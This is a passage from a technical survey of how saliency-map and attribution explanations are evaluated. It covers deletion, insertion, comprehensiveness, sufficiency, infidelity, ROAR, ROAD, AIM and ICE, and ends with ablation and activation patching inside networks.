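The deletion score also depends only on how a map ranks the features. The maps (3, 2, 1, 0) and (100, 2, 1, 0) both score 2.0, although the second greatly exaggerates the importance of *x₁*.

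### Scores for selected words and exact values

For text, researchers often want to test a fixed selection of words, called a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for this. If *R* is the selection, *x*∖*R* the text without those words and *x_R* those words alone, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=S(x)-S(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=S(x)-S(x_R)$$

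where *S* is the probability of the predicted class. High comprehensiveness is good, because the model lost confidence without the words. The second name is confusing, since a low sufficiency score means that the words were sufficient.

In the linear example, selecting *x₁* and *x₂* gives a comprehensiveness of 6 − 1 = 5 and a sufficiency of 6 − 5 = 1. Selecting all four features gives perfect scores of 6 and 0 but doesn't show which features matter, so researchers have to fix the length of the selection. DeYoung and colleagues either set it to the average length that human annotators chose for each dataset, or averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

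Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), tests the sizes of the saliency scores as well as their order. Choose a distribution of changes *I* to subtract from the input, use the map *E* to predict how far each change will lower the output, and average the squared errors:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_i E_i I_i-\big(S(x)-S(x-I)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

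Suppose *I* deletes one feature of the linear model at a time. The map (3, 2, 1, 0) predicts each drop exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The map (6, 4, 2, 0) ranks the features in the same order and has the same deletion score, but its infidelity is (9 + 4 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3.5.

| Score | Claim it tests | Better value |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removing the top-ranked features soon lowers the class score | Low |
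| Insertion | Restoring the top-ranked features soon raises the class score | High |
| Comprehensiveness | The model needs the selected features | High |
| Sufficiency | The selected features are enough by themselves | Low |
| Infidelity | The map predicts how much the output changes | Low |

### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is necessary for an output if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if the output stays the same when that feature alone remains. In the linear model, removing a feature lowers the output by exactly as much as restoring that feature alone raises it, because each feature adds the same amount whatever the others are. The two amounts can differ when features interact. Compare a model that returns the larger of two inputs with one that returns the smaller, both at (1, 1):

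| Inputs kept | max(*x₁*, *x₂*) | min(*x₁*, *x₂*) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| *x₁* only | 1 | 0 |
| *x₂* only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Either input alone is sufficient for the maximum, so the inputs are redundant and neither is necessary, whereas the minimum requires both.

Suppose an explanation selects only *x₁*. For the maximum, its comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible value, and its sufficiency is 0, the best. For the minimum, both scores are 1, which is the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency. A researcher who reported only comprehensiveness would therefore reject the explanation for the maximum and accept it for the minimum.

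The Shapley method gives each input ½ in both models. A user therefore can't tell from a map of Shapley values whether either input alone would have been enough or whether the model needed both.

Deleting features cumulatively, as Samek and colleagues do, helps with redundancy because the second removal can reveal what the first did not. But it works only if the map ranks the redundant features next to each other. Add a third input that the maximum ignores, also equal to 1:

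| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| *x₁*, *x₂*, *x₃* | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| *x₁*, *x₃*, *x₂* | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| *x₃*, *x₁*, *x₂* | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Random average | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The order in the second row finds only one of the two useful features. It scores worse than chance on deletion and no better than an order that starts with the useless feature, but it scores as well as the correct order on insertion. Photographs contain a lot of this kind of redundancy. For example, a dog is still easy to recognize when its left ear is missing.

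Redundant inputs, and inputs that matter only in combination, are also important outside image classification. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to state the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks the reasons with the largest Shapley values. In the paper's example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

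The Shapley method credits each half of the pair with 2 of the 4, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries instead. Yet correcting either half of the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice would. The two reasons on the notice also aren't the most comprehensive pair, since removing both lowers the score by 5.5, while removing the missed payments and the heavy credit use lowers it by 7. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

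### Three scores, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same output. Their model has four on-or-off inputs. Its output is 20 when all are on, and switching an input on never lowers it. Removing each input alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores use each map's top two features.

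| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first map perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any single feature. But it ranks last on sufficiency, because its top two features alone produce an output of only 1, and it also ranks last on comprehensiveness. The model is deterministic and every number is exact, so none of this is due to noise.

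Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the user is supposed to learn from it. This seems right for the scores in the table, which measure different things. But a difference in purpose does not justify every disagreement. If two versions of the same deletion test disagree because they fill the gaps with different colours, the user's purpose may not determine which colour is right.

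### Are the scores reliable?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) used methods from psychological testing to check the scores themselves. The tests used a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, Deep Taylor Decomposition (a relative of LRP), a version of SHAP and an edge detector.

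They first asked whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Krippendorff's alpha measures this:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *Dₒ* is the disagreement between the rankings from different images, and *Dₑ* is the disagreement that chance would produce. A value of 1 means the same ranking every time and 0 means random rankings. Psychologists often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any score was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. For a score that deletes one pixel at a time and correlates the drops with the map, alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.18.

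A low alpha can occur even when the scores are accurate. One method may be more faithful on frogs and another on ships, and an accurate score would then rank them differently. Whether or not the scores are accurate, a method's average over a test set is a poor guide to whether its map for the next image is the best available, even though the large number of images made the averages precise.

Changing the order of deletion had a larger effect. Removing the most relevant pixels first should lower the output quickly, and removing the least relevant first should lower it slowly. The two tests ranked the methods in opposite orders, even though they seem to measure the same thing. Gradient times input and SHAP did best in the first test. In the second, the edge detector did best and gradient times input did worst.

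An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and deleting those areas has little effect on the network. It can therefore do well at finding unimportant pixels without using any information about the network. Methods with negative scores had a separate problem, because they rank lowest the pixels that supposedly count against the class, not the irrelevant ones. On the 1,600 images where the network was less confident, these methods did beat random order.

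Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the scores across images, and took the mostly weak correlations as evidence that the scores don't measure the same thing. Some of these correlations are hard to interpret. For SHAP, the drop from removing the most relevant pixels first had a correlation of 0.77 with the drop from removing the least relevant first. This could reflect strong disagreement between the scores, because a good map should produce a large drop in the first case and a small drop in the second. It could also arise if some images lose their class score quickly whichever pixels are removed, which would raise both drops. Comparing each image's results with random deletions from the same image would help separate these explanations.

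The experiment covers one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that the scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. They recommend that others repeat the checks on their own models and report more than one score.

### Deletion tests on language models

The ERASER results show how much a random control can change the interpretation. On e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, DeYoung and colleagues got these averages:

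| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention weights | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Attention was slightly better than chance at finding words the model needed for its prediction, but clearly worse than chance at finding words that were enough to produce the prediction. The gradient was well above chance at finding necessary words and only just above chance at finding sufficient ones.

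Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built the random control into the score. They tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. They kept only the top 20% of each text's tokens (words or pieces of words) and computed how much of the prediction survived:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{S(x_R)-S(\varnothing)}{S(x)-S(\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ is an empty text. For example, a model is 78% confident that a film review is positive, 72% confident when it sees only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 50% confident when it sees nothing. The retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. They then repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

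The best method depended on the model and the task. On e-SNLI, the gradient had a win rate of 97.2% for one version of Llama and 29.5% for GPT-2. Of the 56 combinations of model, task and method, 18 had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those used the gradient. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations "anti-faithful", which is too strong for most of them. Only two had win rates below 40%, and several were within a point or two of 50%. Their procedure also counts ties as losses, so an explanation as good as chance would tend to score a little under 50%.

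They are also wrong to say that ERASER has no random baselines, since DeYoung and colleagues reported random scores averaged over ten runs. Their actual contribution is to compare each explanation with random selections from the same text and calculate how often a random selection would do as well. On e-SNLI, the win rates of three models barely correlated with how well the selected words matched the words human annotators chose. This is further evidence against using human agreement as a substitute for testing the model.

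Their experiment varied how words were removed, which sometimes reversed the result, but it did not compare many measures. For that comparison, they cite a 2025 study by Zaman and Srivastava, which found that no single measure works across all tasks. This fits the disagreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency in ERASER. A good result on one measure and one task is therefore weak grounds for choosing a method for another task.

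### Methods that resemble the test

LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on six of ERASER's seven datasets. Both LIME and these scores rely on the model's outputs for altered texts, so LIME already measures something close to what the scores test.

RISE raises the same concern, because Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the method and the two scores in the same paper. RISE covers random parts of an image with masks *M* and gives each pixel the average class score over the masks that leave it visible:

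$$E_i=\mathbb{E}_M\big[S(x\odot M)\mid M_i=1\big]$$

The insertion test also shows the network part of the image and records the class score. On ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50, they report:

| Method | Covers or removes parts of the image? | Deletion (low is better) | Insertion (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Yes | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | Yes | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | No | 0.123 | 0.677 |
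| Sliding window | Yes | 0.142 | 0.662 |

A method can resemble the test and still do badly on it, as the last row shows. The sliding window came last even though it deletes inputs about as directly as possible, covering one fixed-size square at a time and recording the drop. Its squares may have been the wrong size for many objects, and covering one at a time misses redundancy between regions.

Results from other researchers are mixed too. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best or joint-best score in four of six comparisons. But on ImageNet, LRP and DeepLIFT had better (lower) deletion scores than RISE, 0.014 against 0.044, although neither works by masking. On MNIST, LIME had the worst deletion score, at 0.388, and no other method scored above 0.151.

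Samek and colleagues argue that their test did not give LRP an unfair advantage, because LRP's rules for passing relevance back through the network do not involve deleting anything. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, but they are right about the rules. A high AOPC for LRP is more informative than a high insertion score for RISE, because LRP does not directly use the measurements by which it is judged.

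Infidelity can be completely circular. If the test deletes one feature at a time, a map that records the drop from each deletion has zero infidelity for every model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* treats this match as a strength. It shows that many existing methods are optimal for particular choices of *I*, and derives new methods by minimising the score.

Building a map from the same deletions used to score it is reasonable if the user wants to know what those deletions do, since measuring them is the best way to find out. But a good score is then not evidence that the map describes the model in any other respect. A fairer test uses deletions that the method did not use, such as larger regions or different combinations of features. For max(*x₁*, *x₂*) at (1, 1), deleting either input alone leaves the output at 1, so a map that records single deletions is (0, 0) and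 has an infidelity of zero on them. Deleting both inputs exposes the error, because the map predicts no change but the output falls from 1 to 0.

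## What to put in place of a deleted input

A deletion test can't just remove a pixel, because an image network needs a value at every position. Researchers have to replace the pixel with something, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the image. The resulting input is often off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. The class score may then fall because the input is unfamiliar, even if the deleted pixels contributed nothing to the original score.

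In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

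### What each replacement leaves and adds

| Replacement | What it can leave behind | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Features that were already close to zero | Black patches with sharp edges, or silence in a recording |
| Average colour | The outline of the deleted region | Flat grey patches |
| Blur | Broad shapes and colours | Soft areas in a sharp picture |
| Random noise | The outline of the deleted region | Speckle, which has many edges |
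| Inpainting by another network | Anything the surroundings imply, perhaps the object itself | Invented details |
| Cutting words out | The remaining words in order | Broken grammar, or a new meaning |
| A special mask token | The number and position of missing words | A symbol the model may never have seen |

Replacing a deleted pixel with zero makes it black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but gives it the average colour if the data are centred on the mean. A black replacement, like a black reference input, can miss black pixels that the network relies on, because it leaves them unchanged. Deletion can also mislead when the result looks natural. Cutting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, so the change in output reflects that positive meaning as well as the missing word.

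Filling the deleted region with realistic content may not help. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained a network to produce saliency maps by covering parts of photographs. With a fixed classifier, the error in locating objects was 36.1% without filling, 36.2% with blur, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two inpainting networks. They used the fillings to produce maps, not to score them, and judged the maps by boxes that people had drawn. The results are therefore weak evidence about faithfulness, but they give no reason to assume that a more sophisticated filling is better.

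### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network learns that grey patches mean nothing, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. They tested 18 versions of saliency methods on ImageNet, the bird collection Birdsnap and the food collection Food 101. For each method and each share of pixels removed, they trained five networks. These are some of the average accuracies on ImageNet, where a lower number is better for the saliency method:

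| Ranking of pixels | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 69.35% | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| Variance of noisy gradients (VarGrad) | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% |

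The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation mostly did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every level of removal, but in their results Guided Backpropagation slightly beat random on all three datasets when 10% of the pixels had been removed.

The poor results also depend on how the test treats negative scores. Ranking from the most positive to the most negative puts pixels with large negative scores last, although the network may be very sensitive to them. Those pixels are then the ones left after the test removes 90% of the image. This may explain why ordinary SmoothGrad did so badly on Birdsnap, where accuracy was still 65.02% with 90% of the pixels gone, against 66.65% for intact photographs. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods, which gives the same ranking as dropping the signs, all three did slightly better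 than random. These methods are therefore close to chance in this test, and below chance only when pixels are ranked by their signed scores.

### A retrained network is a different model

ROAR does not measure how deletion affects the network that produced the maps. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, more than how well it finds those of a particular model. Hooker and colleagues accept that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

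The reply is weaker when accuracy does not drop. Suppose *z* and *η* are independent normal random numbers, and the label is 1 when *z* is positive. A model sees three inputs:

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,\qquad x_3=\eta$$

The model computes *x₁* − *x₂*, which equals *z*, so it is always right. Setting *x₂* to zero leaves it with *z* + *η*, and its accuracy falls to 75%. A model retrained without *x₂* can use *x₁* − *x₃* instead and is still always right. ROAR would therefore rate *x₂* as unimportant, although the original model depends on it.

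Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has the same weakness. They generated data with 16 inputs that shared a strong source of noise, and only four of the inputs contained any signal about the label. When they deleted the other 12 first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until the four informative inputs began to go. They conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly approved a terrible ranking. But the best linear model for such data generally uses the 12 other inputs to cancel the noise, so the original model did rely on them, as the test without retraining indicated. ROAR correctly showed that those inputs contain no signal about the label, which is a fact about the data rather than the model.

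Redundancy causes the same problem in photographs. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that deleting pixels according to Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not reduce accuracy until 70% of them were gone. The deleted pixels may have been irrelevant to the original network, or the retrained network may have learned to use others.

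### The shape of the hole

Retraining also teaches the network to use the shape of the deleted region. If a map marks exactly the strokes of a handwritten 7 and the test paints those pixels grey, the grey pixels still form a 7. A network trained on such images can learn to recognise grey digits, so a perfect map would get a very poor score.

Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, makes this precise. Let *Y* be the label, *M* the set of deleted positions and *X′* the altered image. If the network can see where the holes are, then

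$$I(X';Y)=I(M;Y)+I(X';Y\mid M)$$

The first term on the right is the information that the shape of the hole gives about the class, and the second is what the remaining pixels add. ROAR is meant to measure how much information the deletion destroyed, but the retrained network's accuracy depends on both terms. In the example, only an empty background remains, so the second term is zero, but the first is nearly as large as it could be.

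Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this leakage strongly affects the results of pixel-deletion tests. Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the deleted pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Without the noise, a perfectly smooth patch would show where the pixels had been. If several neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing values together. For example, in a row of pixels with brightness 2, ?, ?, 8, each missing value must be the average of the values beside it, which gives 4 and 6.

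ROAD goes back to testing the original network, which avoids the objection that a retrained network is a different model. Rong and colleagues report that it saves up to 99% of the computation. They also found that different versions of the deletion test agreed more often. The drawback is that filling in deleted pixels from their neighbours can restore the information the test was supposed to remove. If the deleted pixels are scattered over a dog's fur, their neighbours are fur as well, and the filled picture may look much the same as before.

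### Smooth maps get better scores

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested whether a map can improve its score without containing any more information about the network. They blurred finished maps, or replaced each score with the highest score nearby. Neither step uses the network or the image, so neither can add information about the network. Over 81 comparisons for each combination, the retrained accuracy fell, which counts as an improvement, this often:

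| Test | Highest nearby score | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

They also give an example in which a useless map gets a better score than an informative one. Two inputs are independent coin flips, and the label equals the first. One map puts whichever input the explained model uses on top, and the test deletes that input and retrains. If half of the explained models use the first input and half use the second, a retrained model can reach 75% accuracy. A second map always puts the first input on top, so it contains no information about the explained model. It still gets the better score, because deleting the first input every time lowers the retrained accuracy to 50%.

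This proves that a map can get a better ROAR score without being more informative. But blurring real maps may do more than exploit a flaw in the test. It could remove noise and leave a more accurate ranking, just as averaging several thermometer readings gives a better estimate of the temperature even though it discards information about each reading.

A comparison of two random controls is more damaging. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues deleted either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. With half of each image deleted, accuracy after retraining was 70.99% for the pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle. With 90% deleted, it was 61.95% and 5.33%. Neither method uses a network to choose what to delete, so the whole difference comes from the shape of the deleted area.

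Scattered pixels are therefore a poor control for a map that highlights solid regions. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while their random control removed scattered pixels. Part of the methods' apparent success may be due to the shape of the regions they removed. A fairer control would remove similar shapes, for instance by using the map of a different photograph. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is low for smooth maps. In their experiments, total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

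Researchers still use ROAD to guard against leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD scores on ImageNet for three classifiers, both when the most relevant pixels are deleted first and when the least relevant are. The standard deviations over three random seeds were at most 0.003, so the noise in the filling hardly affects the scores. Varying the seed does not, however, test whether smoother maps have an advantage.

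### Training the model to expect missing inputs

Another approach is to train the model being explained on examples with missing features, so that a deletion test no longer gives it a kind of input that was absent from its training. Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed this in 2021, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. The test also applies directly to the model in use, provided its developer trained it this way from the start.

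*F-Fidelity*, a 2025 paper by Zheng, Shirani and others, adapts a finished model instead. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) describe the method in *AIM* as fine-tuning the model with random masks chosen independently of any explanation. Unlike ROAR, this training gives the model no reason to use the masks' shapes, because random masks contain no information about the class. One adapted model can also be used to test every saliency method, whereas ROAR trains new networks for each. But the adapted model differs slightly from the original, and Basu and Chakraborty point out that the procedure needs access to the weights, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

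Phang and colleagues also trained their map-drawing network against classifiers that kept learning from partly covered photographs. Without any filling, the location error fell from 36.1% to 33.2%, and the best inpainting network still brought no improvement. They suggest that these classifiers had learned to handle unnatural images on their own. They also warn that the resulting maps show what any classifier might use, and may be inadequate for explaining a particular one.

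### Replacing text in language models

Basu and Chakraborty's ICE compares an explanation with random selections of the same size, and it uses two ways of removing the words outside the selection. One deletes them. The other, retrieval infill, replaces them with passages from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that would indicate the label. Infill keeps the text at its normal length and preserves much of its natural appearance.

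The choice can reverse the verdict on a method. These are the shares of random selections that the explanation beat for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI:

| Method | Other words cut out | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Attention looks slightly better than the gradient when the other words are cut out, but when they are replaced with other text, attention does worse than chance and the gradient does as well as before.

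The 44-point gap for attention is exceptional. Across the 21 combinations of model and short-text task, the median gap was 1.7 points and the next largest was 11. Cutting gave the higher win rate in 14 of the 21 combinations. On long film reviews, replacement gave the higher rate for four of the seven models, and raised Llama 3.2's rate from 71.3% to 91.8%. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that cutting most of a long review damages the input too severely.

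They argue that the random selections cancel the effect of strange inputs, because the explanation and the control get the same treatment. The gaps show that the choice of replacement still matters. For example, neighbouring words may read more naturally than the same number of scattered ones. Replacement text can also contain evidence of its own. In one of their illustrations, the selected words "gorgeous" and "seductive" end up beside "slow" and "familiar", so the test measures whether the selection can outweigh competing words as well as whether it is enough by itself.

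Mask tokens produced an even larger gap. On 100 short film reviews, GPT-2's attention weights beat 59.8% of random selections when the test deleted words, but only 12.9% when it replaced them with an unknown-word token. Basu and Chakraborty say that masking produces degenerate outputs in models of this kind. Since their procedure counts ties as losses, very low win rates could mean that the model gave nearly the same answer whatever words remained.

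Four of the 18 English results below 50% with cutting were for attention. With replacement text, all four stayed below 50% and three more fell below it.

Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between the two replacements as strong evidence, and check this on cases where they consider the answer known. In four film reviews, the gradient selected uninformative words, usually "a", instead of adjectives such as "gorgeous", and its win rate was 0% in both versions of the test. But the only reason to consider the answer known is that "a" looks like a bad explanation to a person, and their win rates barely correlated with human judgement (between −0.018 and 0.033). Two replacements can also agree because they share a fault. Agreement is still better evidence than a single result, since it rules out explanations that work with only one replacement.

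### Replacing features with adversarial values

Hsieh and colleagues' AIM uses adversarial values, which are small changes chosen to make the network fail. It starts with an altered copy of the whole input, *x*ₐdᵥ, in which every feature stays within a fixed distance of its original value. The researchers set that distance so that accuracy on the fully altered copies is close to chance. The test then copies over only the features that a saliency map selects:

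$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot x_{\text{adv}}$$

where *M* is 1 for selected features and 0 for the rest. There are no black patches, and no neighbouring pixels to restore the missing ones. The researchers measure accuracy as they replace the most relevant features first, and again as they replace the least relevant first. A good map should produce a large gap between the two curves.

They compared AIM with zeros and with a version of ROAD on photographs, sound recordings and EEG (electrical recordings of brain activity). One check uses random maps, for which the gap should be zero. The average gaps, as a share of the accuracy that could be lost, were:

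| Data | AIM | ROAD-style filling | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Sound, by time and frequency | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| EEG, by time | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |

Reversing a random order gives another random order, so the expected gap is zero for any replacement, however strange the inputs look. Hsieh and colleagues take a large gap as a sign that the replacement is biased, but it suggests too few random orders or an asymmetry in how the test selects features. A small gap doesn't prove that the replacement is harmless.

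The accuracy lost with random maps is more informative. On photographs, replacing random features with zeros removed on average 76% of the accuracy that could be lost, compared with 53% for AIM and 54% for ROAD-style filling. The best saliency method removed 84% with zeros, only 8 points more than random maps did. The margin was 20 points with AIM and 27 with ROAD-style filling. Zeros did so much damage by themselves that a good map had little room to do better than a random one.

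Another check ranks the saliency methods twice, once deleting the most relevant features first and once deleting the least relevant first, and compares the two rankings. The rankings agreed best with AIM in 30 of 48 settings. But ROAD-style filling was more consistent on all three ImageNet networks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 against 0.49 to 0.61 for AIM. Filling with zeros gave negative correlations on ImageNet, between −0.62 and −0.31. Tomsett and colleagues had found the same kind of reversal on CIFAR-10, so the problem is not limited to their small network.

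AIM also measures something different from deletion. In the earlier model *S(x)* = 3*x₁* − 2*x₂* at (1, 4), an attack that can move each input by 0.1 lowers *x₁* to 0.9, which reduces the score by 0.3, and raises *x₂* to 4.1, which reduces it by 0.2, so *x₁* matters more. Under deletion, setting *x₁* to zero changes the score by −3 and setting *x₂* to zero changes it by +8, so *x₂* matters more. For a linear model, the best map for AIM is the absolute value of the gradient, whatever the inputs are.

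This gives some methods an advantage. On sound recordings divided by time and frequency, the gradient had a gap of only 0.003 with its signs and 0.427 without them. With ROAD-style filling the signed version was ahead, at 0.657 against 0.367. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the older replacements may favour signed maps in this setting. It is at least as likely that AIM favours unsigned ones, because an attacker can exploit a large negative gradient as easily as a positive one. (On EEG divided by frequency, the signed gradient did better under AIM too, perhaps because dropping the signs of a wave distorts its frequency.)

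Adversarial inputs are also unusual, even when people can't see the difference, so AIM avoids visible artefacts but doesn't isolate the effect of losing information. Its results so far are mostly for convolutional networks, and none are for language models.

### What to require of a deletion result

A reader can judge a reported deletion result only if the researchers supply the following:

- **The replacement:** The exact value after preprocessing, and results for at least one other replacement with different side effects, such as blur as well as grey.
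- **A matched random control:** Many random selections of the same size and a similar shape, with their scores and not only the difference from them.
- **The model:** Whether the test used the original network, a fine-tuned copy or a retrained one, and how accurate it was on intact inputs. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's tests, GPT-2 was right on only 31% to 34% of e-SNLI examples, about chance for three possible answers. Changing the prompt moved the gradient's win rate from 14.7% to 68.6%.
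- **Several amounts:** On German text, GPT-2's gradient beat 54.5% of random selections and attention 47.2% when the test kept a tenth of the words. When it kept half, the figures were 42.0% and 66.6%.
- **The output with everything deleted:** If a network still gives "dog" a probability of 40% for a blank image, then a fall from 90% to 45% has removed nearly all of the evidence that the test can remove.

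If different replacements give different results, the researchers should limit their claim to the conditions they tested. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, they could say that keeping the words with the most attention preserved the prediction better than keeping random words when they deleted the rest, but not when they replaced the rest with other text.

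## Ablating parts inside the network

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing a part inside the network, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction in a layer's activations. They replace the part's activation and measure how the output changes. As with deleted pixels, they have to choose a replacement, and that choice can determine whether the part looks important.

### Zero, mean or a value from another input

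If *h(x)* is a part's activation on input *x*, the effect of replacing it with a value *h̃* is

$$S(x)-S\big(x\mid do(h=\tilde h)\big)$$

Zero ablation sets *h̃* to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the part's average activation over a dataset. Activation patching sets *h̃* to the part's activation on another input, *h(x′)*.

Suppose a unit's value *h* is always 5, and the next unit computes max(0, *h* − 4), which gives 1. Zero ablation of the first unit lowers this output to 0, while mean ablation replaces 5 with 5 and changes nothing. The first unit carries no information about the input, because its value never varies. Zero ablation correctly shows that the network depends on the unit's value, but someone could wrongly conclude from it that the unit detects a feature.

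Mean ablation has its own weakness. Suppose another unit is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the rest, and feeds the same function:

| Replacement | Unit that is always 5 | Unit that is 0 or 10, on an input where it is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Value from another input | 1 | 0 or 6 |

Mean ablation sets the second unit to 5, a value it never normally takes, and the resulting output of 1 never normally occurs either. Patching uses only values that do occur, but it combines a value from one input with activations from another, and that combination may never occur normally.

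Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate patching with a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of the chosen part.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", with the stored activation in place of the part's own.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If patching a part changes the model's answer, the part carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. But a part encoding that the answer should be a city would have much the same activation on both prompts, so patching it would have no effect even if the model couldn't answer without it. Which parts the test can find therefore depends on the second prompt.

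### Units that control objects in generated images

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested units in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into images. They first looked for units whose activations overlapped with an object in the generated image, which a separate network had located. One unit in a GAN that generates images of dining rooms matched the tables, whatever their colour, material or viewpoint.

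A unit can match tables without causing them to appear, so the researchers also forced units off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to a high value. For a set of units *U* and an object *c*, they defined the average causal effect as

$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}[s_c(\text{image with } U \text{ on})]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(\text{image with } U \text{ off})]$$

where *s_c* records where the object appears. They then searched for the sets of units with the largest effect.

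In a GAN that generates images of conference rooms, turning off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, and other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network has learned that a conference room must have them. Alternatively, 20 units may have been too few, since 31 units matched tables or parts of tables in one layer of the dining-room GAN.

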